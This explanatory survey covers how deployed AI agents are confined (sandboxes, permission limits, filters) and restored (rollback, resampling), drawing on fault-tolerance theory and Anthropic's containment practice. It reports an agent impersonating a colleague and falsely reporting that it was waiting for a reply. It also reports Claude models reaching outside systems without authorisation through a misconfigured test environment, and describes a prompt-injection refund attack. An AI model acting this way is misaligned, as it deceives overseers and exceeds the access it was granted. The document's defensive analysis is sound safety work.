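# Confining and restorative safety mechanisms for deployed AI systems

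## What separates confining a system from restoring it?

People who run deployed AI systems protect them in two broad ways. A confining mechanism is a fixed limit that stops certain actions or outputs before they take effect, such as a database account that can read records but not change them. A restorative mechanism detects that the system has left a safe state and acts to return it to one, such as a program that detects damaged records and replaces them with last night's copy. A safe state is a condition of the model, its memory and its surroundings that meets a stated safety requirement.

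The contrast matters more now that agents run for hours and change real repositories, databases and payment accounts. Agents are language models that act through tools over many steps. A long run offers many chances for errors that no limit was designed to prevent, and can leave a lot to repair. In May 2026, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advised organisations that adopt agents to plan for unexpected behaviour, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by TinyFish.

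### A coding agent and a billing service

Suppose a company's billing service charges some customers twice whenever the payment provider is slow to reply, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent has a copy of the source code, a shell for running commands and tests, and an account on the customer database so it can look up who was charged twice. It can also access the company's email and the payment provider, which issues refunds.

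The language model produces only text. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs its loop, calls its tools and keeps its records. *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of that loop. The harness assembles a context (the engineer's request, the files read so far, earlier results) and sends it to the model, which returns a response. If the response contains a tool call, a structured request to run a particular tool with particular arguments, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the next context. Otherwise, the job ends. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent, which is sensible here because many safety mechanisms are in the harness and an operator can change them without retraining anything.

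Forty steps into the job, the model wrongly concludes that duplicate customer records cause the double charges. It proposes a command that would delete several thousand records, many of which belong to real customers.

A sandbox, a permission limit or a filter might stop this. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach. If the agent's shell runs in one that holds only a test database, the command deletes only test records. A permission limit is a rule on which tools, data or accounts a system may use, and how. If the agent has a read-only account, the real database would reject the command. A filter checks inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Lin and colleagues use one that gives each proposed tool call a risk score between 0 and 1, blocks calls above an upper threshold and passes doubtful ones to a second model. A call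 that drops a whole database scores 0.95.

If the command does run, the engineer needs a way to undo its effects. A checkpoint is a saved copy of chosen parts of a system's state, and a rollback replaces the current state of those parts with the copy. If the harness copied the database at step 39, a rollback restores the customer records. Resampling works on a much smaller scale. The harness discards the model's output or proposed action and draws another, which may well differ because models usually generate text with some randomness.

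### Three questions that tell the kinds apart

To tell a confining mechanism from a restorative one, we can ask whether it acts before or after the system leaves the safe state, whether it needs a detector while the system runs, and whether it needs a known safe state to return to.

The two mechanisms act at different times. The read-only account was in force before the agent started and would reject the deletion at any step, whereas the rollback can act only after the records are gone. Information security has classified controls by timing for some years. The standard ISO/IEC 27002:2022 labels them preventive, detective or corrective, according to whether they work best before, during or after an incident (IsecT, 2025). *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the timeline for agents into five stages, from defences before the model has planned anything to recovery after an effect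 has occurred. The paper also notes that early checks can prevent damage but have little to examine except text and intentions, while later checks can examine real behaviour but may come too late for anything irreversible.

A detector is whatever decides that a state, output or action is unsafe, and it can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. The read-only account doesn't need a detector, because the database rejects every write. This makes the limit dependable, but it also means the agent cannot correct a customer record when the repair requires it. A rollback depends completely on detection, because the checkpoint isn't used until someone or something finds that customers are missing.

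Every restorative mechanism needs a detector, and so do some confining ones, including many filters. A filter that blocks every deletion by a fixed rule behaves much like a permission limit, while one that uses a second model to judge whether a command looks dangerous has an error rate. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that deterministic checks are only as reliable as their rules, whereas the error of a learned check needs to be measured on the data it will receive in deployment.

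The main difference is that to restore an agent, an operator needs an earlier state worth returning to and some reason to believe that state was safe, whereas to confine it, the operator needs to know what to forbid. Suppose an agent misreads the customer table at step 12 and writes the mistake into its notes. The harness saves the notes and the database at step 30, and the agent then deletes customer records because of the mistake. Rolling back from step 40 to that save restores the records, but it also restores the mistaken notes, so the agent may propose the same deletion again.

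| Mechanism | When it acts | Detector at run time? | Safe state to return to? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Before | No | No | Confining |
| Permission limit | Before | No | No | Confining |
| Filter that only blocks | Before the action takes effect | Often | No | Confining |
| Rollback | After | Yes | Yes, a checkpoint | Restorative |
| Filter that triggers resampling | After the bad output, before its effect | Yes | Yes, the context before that output | Both |
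| Shutdown | Usually after | Yes, often a person | No | Stops the system, restores nothing |

### Cases on the line

A filter that triggers a new draw both confines and restores. In the loop that Lin and colleagues describe, when the filter blocks a tool call, the harness returns to the top of the loop and asks the model for another response. The block confines because the call never runs. The new draw restores, in a small way, because it discards a bad output and resumes from the point before it. When the check flags the call as caused by an attacker's planted instructions, the harness also rolls the environment back to a checkpoint, which restores, and restricts the tools the agent may use from then on, which confines. If the planted instructions are still in the context, a new draw on its own starts from an unsafe state every time.

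Wang and colleagues group isolation with rollback as a measure that deals with an action's effects afterwards, even though a sandbox looks like the purest case of confinement. Their entry for what isolation can restore is "Discard the sandbox", which works as long as every effect stayed inside. If the billing agent wrecks a test database in a container, the engineer can delete the container and start a fresh one from the same image without working out what the agent changed. Chen and colleagues build on this property with a runtime that sends an agent's local changes to shadow state, a provisional copy that becomes real only after validation. In their tests, a rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and all 15 checks on whether work could resume correctly afterwards passed.

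A sandbox makes rollback easy but not automatic. It provides a safe starting point and confines any damage, but a separate detector is needed to determine when to discard the sandbox. Chen and colleagues note that ordinary sandboxing also leaves open which of its outputs should reach the real system. It therefore seems best to call the sandbox a confining mechanism that makes a restorative one easy to build.

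A safety filter in the control-engineering sense is harder to classify because it has features of both kinds of mechanism. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language-model agents. Its filter has a monitor, which estimates whether a proposed action still leaves some way to avoid failure later, and a fallback policy, which supplies a different action if not. The filter intervenes before the failure, as a confining mechanism does. But like a restorative mechanism, it depends on a detector and a route to safety, and it changes what the agent does instead of only forbidding something.

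Pandya and colleagues propose this because they think blocking is often the wrong response. In their example, an agent is driving a car at speed towards an obstacle, and refusing to steer causes the crash. The same objection applies to shutdown. Switching off the billing agent halfway through a rewrite of the customer table prevents further changes, but it leaves half the table in the old format and half in the new, and the billing service can't read either half properly. Switching off a chatbot with no tools may satisfy the safety requirement and leave nothing to restore, but whether this is true of an agent depends on what it has already done.

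Wang and colleagues describe a case from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository over the company chat. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. After the run stopped at 22 minutes, the agent was no longer doing anything, but the account still had the wrong name.

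### Undo and damage confinement in GoEX

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to pair confinement with restoration for language-model agents. It describes a runtime for actions that language models generate. The paper observes that people find it hard to read a model's code and predict what it will do, and much easier to look at the result. Reviewing results means letting the action go ahead first, so the user needs some protection when the result is bad. *GoEX* offers "undo" for reversible actions and "damage confinement" for irreversible ones.

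Undo can work by reversal or versioning. Reversal performs an opposite action, such as deleting a message that the agent has just posted. The runtime looks up the opposite action in a table of known pairs and, if it finds none, has the language model write one. The model may get it wrong once before the table records the failure. Versioning keeps the earlier state. For files, the runtime uses Git version control; for databases, it holds a transaction open until the user commits the change or rolls it back. Versioning can guarantee a return to the earlier state, but it reduces performance. Reversal lets other people keep using the database, but when the model has written the undo command, recovery depends on that command being correct. If the billing agent had worked under versioning, its deletion would have stayed provisional until the engineer had looked at it.

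Patil and colleagues use email as their standard example of an action that can't be undone, since a sent message can't be recalled after a short while. For such actions, the runtime instead limits what the agent can do. A user can let the agent read mail but not send it, or the runtime can hand over credentials only for a service that the user's request mentions, which it identified at the time by simple text matching. Patil and colleagues tie these limits to how much risk the user will accept. Someone might accept a pizza delivered to the wrong address but still not want the agent to have access to their bank account.

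The two halves of the design also depend on each other. Git cannot track files outside its own directory, so GoEX makes the undo complete by confining the agent to that directory. GoEX relies throughout on a person to detect problems by inspecting the outcome. That suits someone who asks for one Slack message at a time, but it looks much weaker for an agent that makes hundreds of changes overnight. *GoEX* is a design paper and does not test how often the generated undo commands work.

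### Other names for the same line

"Confining" and "restorative" are descriptive labels. The literature has no standard terms for the two kinds of mechanism, although several papers draw a similar distinction. Lin and colleagues name two of their four layers Constrain and Correct. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) puts an independent validator in front of every action and saves state before destructive ones, so that they can be rolled back if the validator was wrong. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts resistance with resilience, but its resistance includes safety training, which sets no fixed limits. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) separates containment from repair, but its containment can mean stopping an effect that is already under way.

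Both words have existing uses that could mislead when each is read on its own. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) defines confinement as any measure built into an AI system that keeps it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world, which is a much broader aim than protecting a customer table. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) pairs confinement with switching the system off. In control theory, *Restorative Control and the Limits of Safe Model Discrimination* (Myers, 2026) uses "restorative control" for a temporary intervention whose benefit outlasts it, as when a leukaemia patient stays in remission after treatment stops.

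Restoration is also easier to overlook than confinement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts safeguards for advanced models into five types. These cover sandboxes, permissions and filters, but none is about returning a system to an earlier safe condition.

Systems-safety engineering comes closest to requiring both confinement and restoration. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives three requirements from each hazardous state: the system must not enter that state, there must be a way back to a safe state if it does, and there must be a way to recover from any losses that have occurred. For an agent that has used more access than its task needed, the last requirement means cutting its permissions back to the minimum, revoking any credentials it derived, removing accounts it created and restoring the settings it changed.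 Fault-tolerant computing has formal counterparts to the first two requirements, called closure and convergence.

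## What can each kind guarantee in theory?

*Closure and convergence* (Arora and Gouda, 1993) formally defines what it means for a system to tolerate a class of faults. The definition starts from a set of legal states, in which the system works as it should. Closure means that faults may push the system out of the legal set but never out of some larger set, however long they continue. Convergence means that once the faults stop, the system eventually returns to a legal state. Roughly, a confining mechanism provides closure and a restorative mechanism provides convergence.

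Gärtner (1999), in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, illustrates the definition with a program that alternates a variable x between 1 and 2. The only fault sets x to 0, and an extra instruction sets x to 1 whenever it is 0. The legal states are 1 and 2, and the larger set, called the fault span, is 0, 1 and 2. If something set x to 3, no instruction would apply and the program would be stuck. The guarantee therefore covers only the faults the designer listed. A designer who also expects 3 can add an instruction for it, which widens the fault span.

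Suppose the billing agent works in a container with a test database and no network connection. It can change only the container, so the fault span is the set of all possible container states. Replacing the container restores a legal state from any of them. If the agent can also send email, a wrong message to a customer puts the system in a state like x = 3, because replacing the container doesn't unsend the message.

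### Safety kept or lost, service regained or not

A program's specification usually has two parts. A safety property rules out something bad, such as a customer record disappearing without the engineer's approval. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as a fix for the double charges. By definition, nothing later in a run can undo a violation of a safety property. A rollback can restore the deleted records, but they were missing for a while, and the billing service may have skipped those customers in that time.

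Arora and Kulkarni (1998), in *Detectors and Correctors*, use this split to define three kinds of fault tolerance. A fail-safe system keeps its safety property when faults occur but may stop making progress. A nonmasking system may violate safety for a time but eventually works correctly again. A masking system stays safe and also finishes its work, so its users needn't notice the fault. Gärtner arranges these in a two-by-two table, and the billing agent's mechanisms fit into it like this:

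| | Service resumes | Service may not resume |
|---|---|---|
| Safety kept | Masking: the agent works on a copy of the database, and the harness discards a damaged copy, tries again and releases only a correct result | Fail-safe: a sandbox keeps the deletion away from the real records, but the agent may never finish the job |
| Safety lost | Nonmasking: the deletion reaches the real database, and a rollback later restores the records | No tolerance: the deletion reaches the real database and nobody has a checkpoint |

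A system's place in the table depends on which faults we consider. In Gärtner's example, the ground control system for the Ariane 5 rocket was masking for a single failure, because it could lose one component and continue the launch, and fail-safe for two successive failures, because it would then stop in a safe state. Similarly, a database copy combined with a retry is masking only for damage that the harness detects before it releases the copy.

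Arora and Kulkarni use a program that reads the value at a memory address to show what each kind of tolerance requires. The fault is that the address may be missing, and the unprotected program then returns an arbitrary value. A fail-safe version checks that the address is present, sets a flag, and reads only once the flag is set. If the address never appears, this version waits forever. A nonmasking version fetches the missing address but doesn't wait for it, so it may return a wrong value before it returns the right one. The masking version fetches the address, checks that it is present, and then reads.

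Arora and Kulkarni call the check a detector and the fetch a corrector. They list rollback recovery among the familiar correctors. They prove that when a designer adds protection to an unprotected program, fail-safe versions contain detectors, nonmasking versions contain correctors, and masking versions contain both.

Their definition of a detector is much too strict for most AI monitors to meet. A detector may set its flag only when the condition it checks for holds. If the condition persists, the detector must eventually set the flag and keep it set until the condition ends. A database's check on an account's rights can meet this standard, so it counts as a detector even though we wouldn't normally call it a monitor. A classifier that sometimes passes a dangerous command doesn't meet the standard, so the proofs don't apply to a system that relies on one. Gärtner adds that detectors and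 correctors must themselves withstand the faults they guard against. A rollback script fails this requirement if the agent can overwrite it.

### One inequality that confines and restores

Control engineering has its own version of safety and liveness for systems whose state changes continuously, such as cars and robots. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) treats safety as staying inside a set of states and liveness as approaching a target.

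A Lyapunov function V can be used to prove that a system moves towards a target. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If a controller keeps dV/dt at or below −c·V for some positive number c, V shrinks towards zero and the system approaches the target.

A barrier function h marks out the safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The controller must keep

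dh/dt ≥ −a·h

for some positive number a. Deep inside the set, h is large and the system may head for the edge quickly. Near the edge it has to slow down, and at the edge h may not fall at all. To see why this is enough, multiply h by exp(a·t). The inequality implies that this product never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·exp(−a·t). If h starts at or above zero, it stays there.

Some older conditions did not allow h to decrease anywhere in the safe set, which would stop a car from moving any closer to an obstacle a kilometre away. The newer condition is less restrictive. A safety filter built on it passes on the ordinary controller's commands unchanged while they satisfy the inequality, and otherwise changes them only as much as needed to satisfy it.

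The derivation doesn't require h to start above zero. If the system starts outside the safe set at h = −1, and the controller can satisfy the inequality there too, then h(t) ≥ −exp(−a·t), and this lower bound rises towards zero. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, simulate this with an object near a wall. The wall is at 1 metre, the safe set begins at 3 metres, and the object's ordinary controller tries to drive it to 0 metres, on the far side of the wall. Here h is the position minus 3, and a is 3 per second. When the object starts at 2 metres, where h = −1, the filter pushes it away from the wall, and after one second it is at about 2.95 metres. When it starts at 5 metres, it moves towards the wall until it reaches 3.6 metres, where the filter begins to override the ordinary controller. The object then slows down and never crosses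 the 3-metre line.

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, prove the general result that the same condition can both confine a system and restore it. Outside the safe set, −h is positive and shrinking, so it works as a Lyapunov function with the whole safe set as its target. Ames and colleagues point out that this is useful in practice because noise and modelling errors may push a real system out of the safe set, and the controller will then drive it back. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) notes that if the condition holds in every state, the system approaches the safe set from any starting point. The counterpart in computing is a self-stabilising program, which recovers from any state.

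However, the bound −exp(−a·t) approaches zero without reaching it, so the inequality alone doesn't guarantee that the system gets back inside the safe set by any particular time. If a persistent disturbance pushes h down at a rate of up to d, the inequality weakens to dh/dt ≥ −a·h − d, which guarantees only that the system approaches the larger set where h ≥ −d/a. In the wall example, a steady push of 0.3 metres per second could hold the object 0.1 metres outside the safe set. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and a similar balance between disturbance and restoring pull appears in models of how conversations drift.

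A system may also meet disaster on its way back to safety. In a second simulation by Moon and colleagues, the controller sets the object's acceleration instead of its velocity. An object that starts 5 metres from the wall and moves towards it at 25 metres per second crashes, although 5 metres is a safe distance and the simulation places no limit on acceleration. The standard guarantee for such a system depends on speed as well as position, and at 5 metres it covers approach speeds only up to 9 metres per second.

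Moon and colleagues fix this by making the restoring push grow without limit as the object nears the wall. They prove that an object that starts between the wall and the safe distance never hits the wall and eventually approaches the safe distance again. This guarantee closely resembles closure in an outer set combined with convergence to an inner one. But achieving it may take enormous force, and a real motor or brake can supply only a limited amount.

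### What changes when the system is a language model

Arora and Kulkarni assume that only finitely many faults occur in a run, because a system generally can't guarantee progress if faults never stop. An attacker who plants new instructions on every web page an agent visits violates this assumption. The harness can roll the agent back after each attack, but the agent may never finish its task. Closure doesn't depend on the faults stopping. A read-only account protects the customer table however many times the attacker tries to change it, provided the attacker can't get other credentials. Confinement therefore has the stronger guarantee against a persistent attacker, though rollback can still help if the attacks pause long enough for the agent to recover and get some work done.

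Restoring data does not correct an agent's faulty goal. *Self-stabilizing Total-order Broadcast* (Lundström, Raynal and Schiller, 2022) describes a system that can recover from arbitrary corruption of its stored data, as long as its program code stays intact. In an agent, the model's weights are part of the program because they largely determine what happens next. If training has given the model a goal that conflicts with the engineer's, the agent may delete the records again after the database is restored.

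We could instead treat the harness as the program and the model as a faulty component. Because the fault is then permanent, any guarantee has to come from limits on what the model can reach, not from convergence.

Fault-tolerant computing has methods for handling components that misbehave permanently, even maliciously, but these methods need enough working components to outvote the faulty ones. Arora and Kulkarni give the example of several processes that must agree on a decision. Tolerating f faulty processes requires at least 3f + 1 processes in total, so a system of four can tolerate one faulty process. Four copies of the same model wouldn't help here, because they would all have the same bad goal.

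The mathematics also requires a safe set that someone can compute. An agent's distance from serious harm usually isn't easy to measure, unlike its distance from a wall. Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes. In one of their examples, a shopping assistant must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The safe set contains only the states from which some course of action would keep the balance above that level forever. If the assistant has signed a contract that it can't cancel and that will empty the account next month, the current state is outside the safe set even though the balance is high enough today, because no fallback policy can prevent the failure. Irreversible actions can easily create states like this.

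To find the safe set, Pandya and colleagues assign each state a value that measures how close the agent would come to failure if it did everything it could to avoid failing. A negative value means that failure is certain. Computing these values exactly isn't practical for an agent that works with text, so they train an approximation with reinforcement learning. The approximation may be a good monitor, but the theoretical guarantee applies only to the exact values.

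This is a common difficulty with learned safety certificates. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list as an open problem whether a learned Lyapunov function remains valid despite approximation errors and unfamiliar data. They also find that the main obstacle to scaling is deployment in high-dimensional or partially observable settings. Language-model agents usually operate in settings that are both.

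### A proof for text generation, and its conditions

In October 2026, *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues) applied these tools to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The paper models the network as a continuous system, with depth treated as time. A classifier scores the last token (a small unit of text) for toxicity, and h is a fixed threshold minus that score. The filter adjusts the internal representation of the first token, which affects the last one through the network's attention mechanism.

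An earlier barrier filter kept h above zero but could let it come arbitrarily close, so a small error might push the text past the threshold. Singh and colleagues add a minimum margin and a higher target level. Their barrier Lyapunov function grows without limit as h falls towards the margin. When the function exceeds its value at the target level, the filter makes the excess shrink exponentially. They prove that h never falls below its starting value or the target level, whichever is lower, and that if h starts below the target level, the filter restores it to that level exponentially.

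The theorem applies only to prompts that start above the margin and aren't approaching it too quickly, so it doesn't cover recovery from text that is already toxic. The filter restores a comfortable distance from the edge of the safe set when the text starts inside that set.

The proof also requires surjectivity, meaning that changes to the first token can move the last token's representation in every direction. At any single point, this holds for almost all possible weights, but the exceptional weights can differ from point to point, and generation passes through many points. Before relying on the guarantee, an operator would have to check each trained model's attention weights to confirm that a certain determinant is nonzero throughout the region where the model will operate. The classifier's score must also respond to small changes in the last token everywhere in that region, and the guarantee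 no longer applies if generation leaves it.

Even a model that passes these checks would differ from the one in the proof, which leaves out discrete layers, finite numerical precision and random token sampling, and allows the filter to make adjustments of any size. The guarantee also applies only to the classifier's score, so a toxic sentence that the classifier rates as harmless can still meet the guarantee. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models.

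Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a toy transformer with two tokens and one attention head. In 150 undisturbed trials, no run crossed the toxicity threshold, but 1.3% breached the margin that the theorem guarantees. They suggest that this is because the simulated filter updates at intervals, whereas the proof applies to continuous updates. They then added an adversarial disturbance to the filter's adjustments, with 40 trials at each strength. At a strength of 0.10, 18% of runs with the new filter crossed the threshold, compared with 55% for the earlier filter. At 0.20, the figures were 65% and 78%. Even without disturbance, the new filter used more than 50 times as much control effort as the earlier one.

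## How do sandboxes, permission limits and filters confine a system, and how do they fail?

Operators confine agents mostly with ordinary security engineering, which protects only to the extent that it is built correctly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Sandboxes and permission limits cap the damage, while most filters only make failure less likely.

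### Sandboxes

To build a sandbox for the billing agent, an operator has to decide what the agent's programs can reach. The operator puts only a copy of the source code inside, so a command that searches for the engineer's home directory finds nothing. The sandbox blocks outgoing network connections except to a few approved destinations, such as a server for software packages. It also hides the machine's other running programs, so the agent's commands can't inspect or stop them.

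Credentials need the most care, because a password that works from anywhere greatly weakens the other limits. A service outside the sandbox can hold the password for the payment provider and attach it only to approved requests. Anthropic points out that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never contained them, whether the threat is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

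An operator can enforce these rules at several layers of the computer. Programs open files and connections by sending requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a process sandbox, the machine's own kernel checks each request against a list of rules. gVisor, a widely used isolation tool, gives a container a substitute kernel that handles most requests, so fewer reach the real one. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and software called a hypervisor isolates it from the host computer. A program that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

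Anthropic uses a different layer for each of its three main agent products:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Barrier | What a misbehaving agent could damage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container that lasts for one session | The contents of that container | No lasting workspace or access to the user's files |
| Claude Code | The user's computer | Process sandbox | The local workspace | The user has to judge shell commands |
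| Claude Cowork | The user's computer | Virtual machine | The folders the user has shared with it | Starting a full virtual machine |

The choice depends partly on who the users are. Claude Code is for programmers, who can usually tell what a shell command will do and can sensibly grant an exception. Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic decided they needed a boundary that doesn't rely on their judgement.

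A limit's reliability also depends on whether it is enforced from inside or outside the barrier. Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms, and Anthropic expects only two to survive if the agent gains full control of the virtual machine, because only those two operate outside the machine's kernel. An agent with that control could disable the other four, just as an agent can disable a rollback script by overwriting it.

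Strong isolation can hide the evidence that would lead an operator to roll an agent back. The virtual machine that confines Claude in Cowork also keeps out the security software that companies run on their employees' computers. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Permission limits

The billing agent can't do its job entirely inside a sandbox, because the customer database and the payment provider are outside it. Permission limits control what the agent can do with those services. The guiding rule is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. The billing agent needs to read the customer table, write to one branch of the source code and run tests, but it doesn't need to send email.

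Rules for individual tools can do more than allow or forbid their use. An operator might let the agent issue refunds, but only to customers the ledger shows were charged twice, and only up to the duplicate amount. Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Each setting leaves some harm possible. For example, an agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with meaningless data. Cowork's virtual machine also receives a token with reduced rights that lasts for one session, and an administrator can revoke it without locking out the user.

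The facts that justified a permission can change after an operator grants it. An operator can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, but the owner of a remote tool can change what it does at any time after approval. Anthropic therefore recommends trying unfamiliar remote tools on fake data first.

Some actions are too varied to be covered by rules written in advance, so many agents ask a person for approval. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required approval before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. An approval prompt is a permission limit that relies on a person to spot harmful actions, so it is less reliable when that person pays less attention.

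Ordinary permissions also don't track where an instruction or a value came from. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent will read. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to refund everyone who was charged twice, and a customer's complaint contains a hidden instruction to send a large refund to another account. The agent has permission to issue refunds, so the payment provider would treat the request as valid.

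*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that bases permission for tool calls on where the data came from. One language model writes a short program for the task from the engineer's request, without access to the untrusted text. A second model reads the complaints and extracts values such as names and amounts, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and who may see it, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. If the policy requires refund amounts to come from the ledger, an amount from a complaint fails the check.

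The hidden instruction can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the complaint, but it can still corrupt a value the program uses. If the engineer asks the agent to reply to whatever address a customer gives, the attacker can supply a false address, and only a suitable policy would stop the reply. Someone has to write those policies, and the design suits tasks that the first model can plan without seeing the data. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That seems a fairly small loss in performance for a limit that doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

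This works because of the labels. Anthropic describes a looser arrangement in which a subordinate agent reads untrusted content and passes structured facts to the main agent, which can also keep an attacker's text away from the main agent. But if the main agent trusts those facts more than it would trust the original page because they came from another agent, the attacker can use them to manipulate it.

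### Filters

Developers mostly rely on classifiers to guard against misuse. These are usually smaller models that score text for a particular kind of danger. The Frontier Model Forum lists two other types: general language models that apply a written policy, and probes, which check the main model's internal activity for signs of danger.

The filters on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic made generally available in June 2026, cover areas such as cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff write rules that separate allowed content from restricted content, produce training examples from those rules, and train a classifier on the examples. The resulting checks run on every request and can block a reply before it starts or cut it off partway through.

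The developer also has to choose a threshold, the score at which the filter blocks a request. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that misses 5% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will block 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold may catch some of the remaining five but will also block more harmless requests. Because dangerous requests are rare, even a good classifier can produce many more false alarms than correct blocks.

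Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms when it launched Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology queries, including ones that were very likely harmless, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after the block. If the filter only refuses, a student asking about cell biology gets no answer. Anthropic instead hands the request to a weaker model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how developers' software can detect a block and send the request on to Claude Opus 4.8, on Anthropic's servers or from the developer's own program. By August, blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. The student gets a slightly worse answer, and an attacker gets only what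 the weaker model can provide. Because false alarms do less harm this way, a low threshold is easier to justify.

A handover to a weaker model limits what the user can learn, but not what the model can do with its tools. If a security-related step in the billing repair triggers the filter, the weaker model may continue the job with the same database account, and it may be more likely to make a mistake with it.

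Charging for blocked requests can also make it expensive to probe a filter. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company charges for some requests that its filter blocks before any reply, including some flagged for biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks. As of September 2026, it charged only in the categories with the lowest false alarm rates, so that it would rarely bill people for requests blocked by mistake.

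False alarms have since fallen. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its biology rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology handovers by about 85% in its tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a further improvement in November, when Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 overall, about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and about 40% fewer in biology. Professional users still encounter many blocks because Anthropic still restricts work, such as virology and drug design, that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

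A filter that blocks less often isn't necessarily more accurate, since raising its threshold would have the same effect. It matters more whether the filter now misses more. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's, and when it tested the previous version in September, it found no jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) of critical severity. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because testers can't count the attacks they didn't think of.

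Filters also need much less computation than they used to. Anthropic's first published "constitutional classifiers", in early 2025, added about 24% to the computation needed to answer a request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computation. This system used one-fortieth of the computation of the single large classifier it was compared with, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic, or about 500 requests in a million.

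Developers can combine filters with permission limits by applying different filters to different users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable has strict filters and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser filters and is for organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* adds another option, which is to give users only certain outputs, such as a fix for a security flaw, without letting them talk to the model directly. This gives them far less opportunity to steer it towards an attack.

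### Faulty and misconfigured barriers

Confinement fails most simply when the barrier doesn't do what its owner thinks it does. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. By the time the program displayed its consent prompt, it had already read and acted on the project's settings. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer.

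Anthropic found that the standard components across its products, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, held up well, while its own custom software was often the weakest part. This is one company's experience, but it probably applies more widely, because attackers have been testing the standard components for years. An operator who builds a sandbox should therefore devote most of the review to the custom code that connects these components.

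A well-designed barrier can also fail because it is misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. As is normal for such tests, the models were also running without the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic puts on its released products.

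Nobody noticed the error at the time. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records, but that search missed a set of records that also involved internet access. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. When a barrier is missing, an agent's work may look normal until the agent reaches a system it shouldn't, so it makes sense to test a sandbox by trying forbidden connections from inside it before the agent starts.

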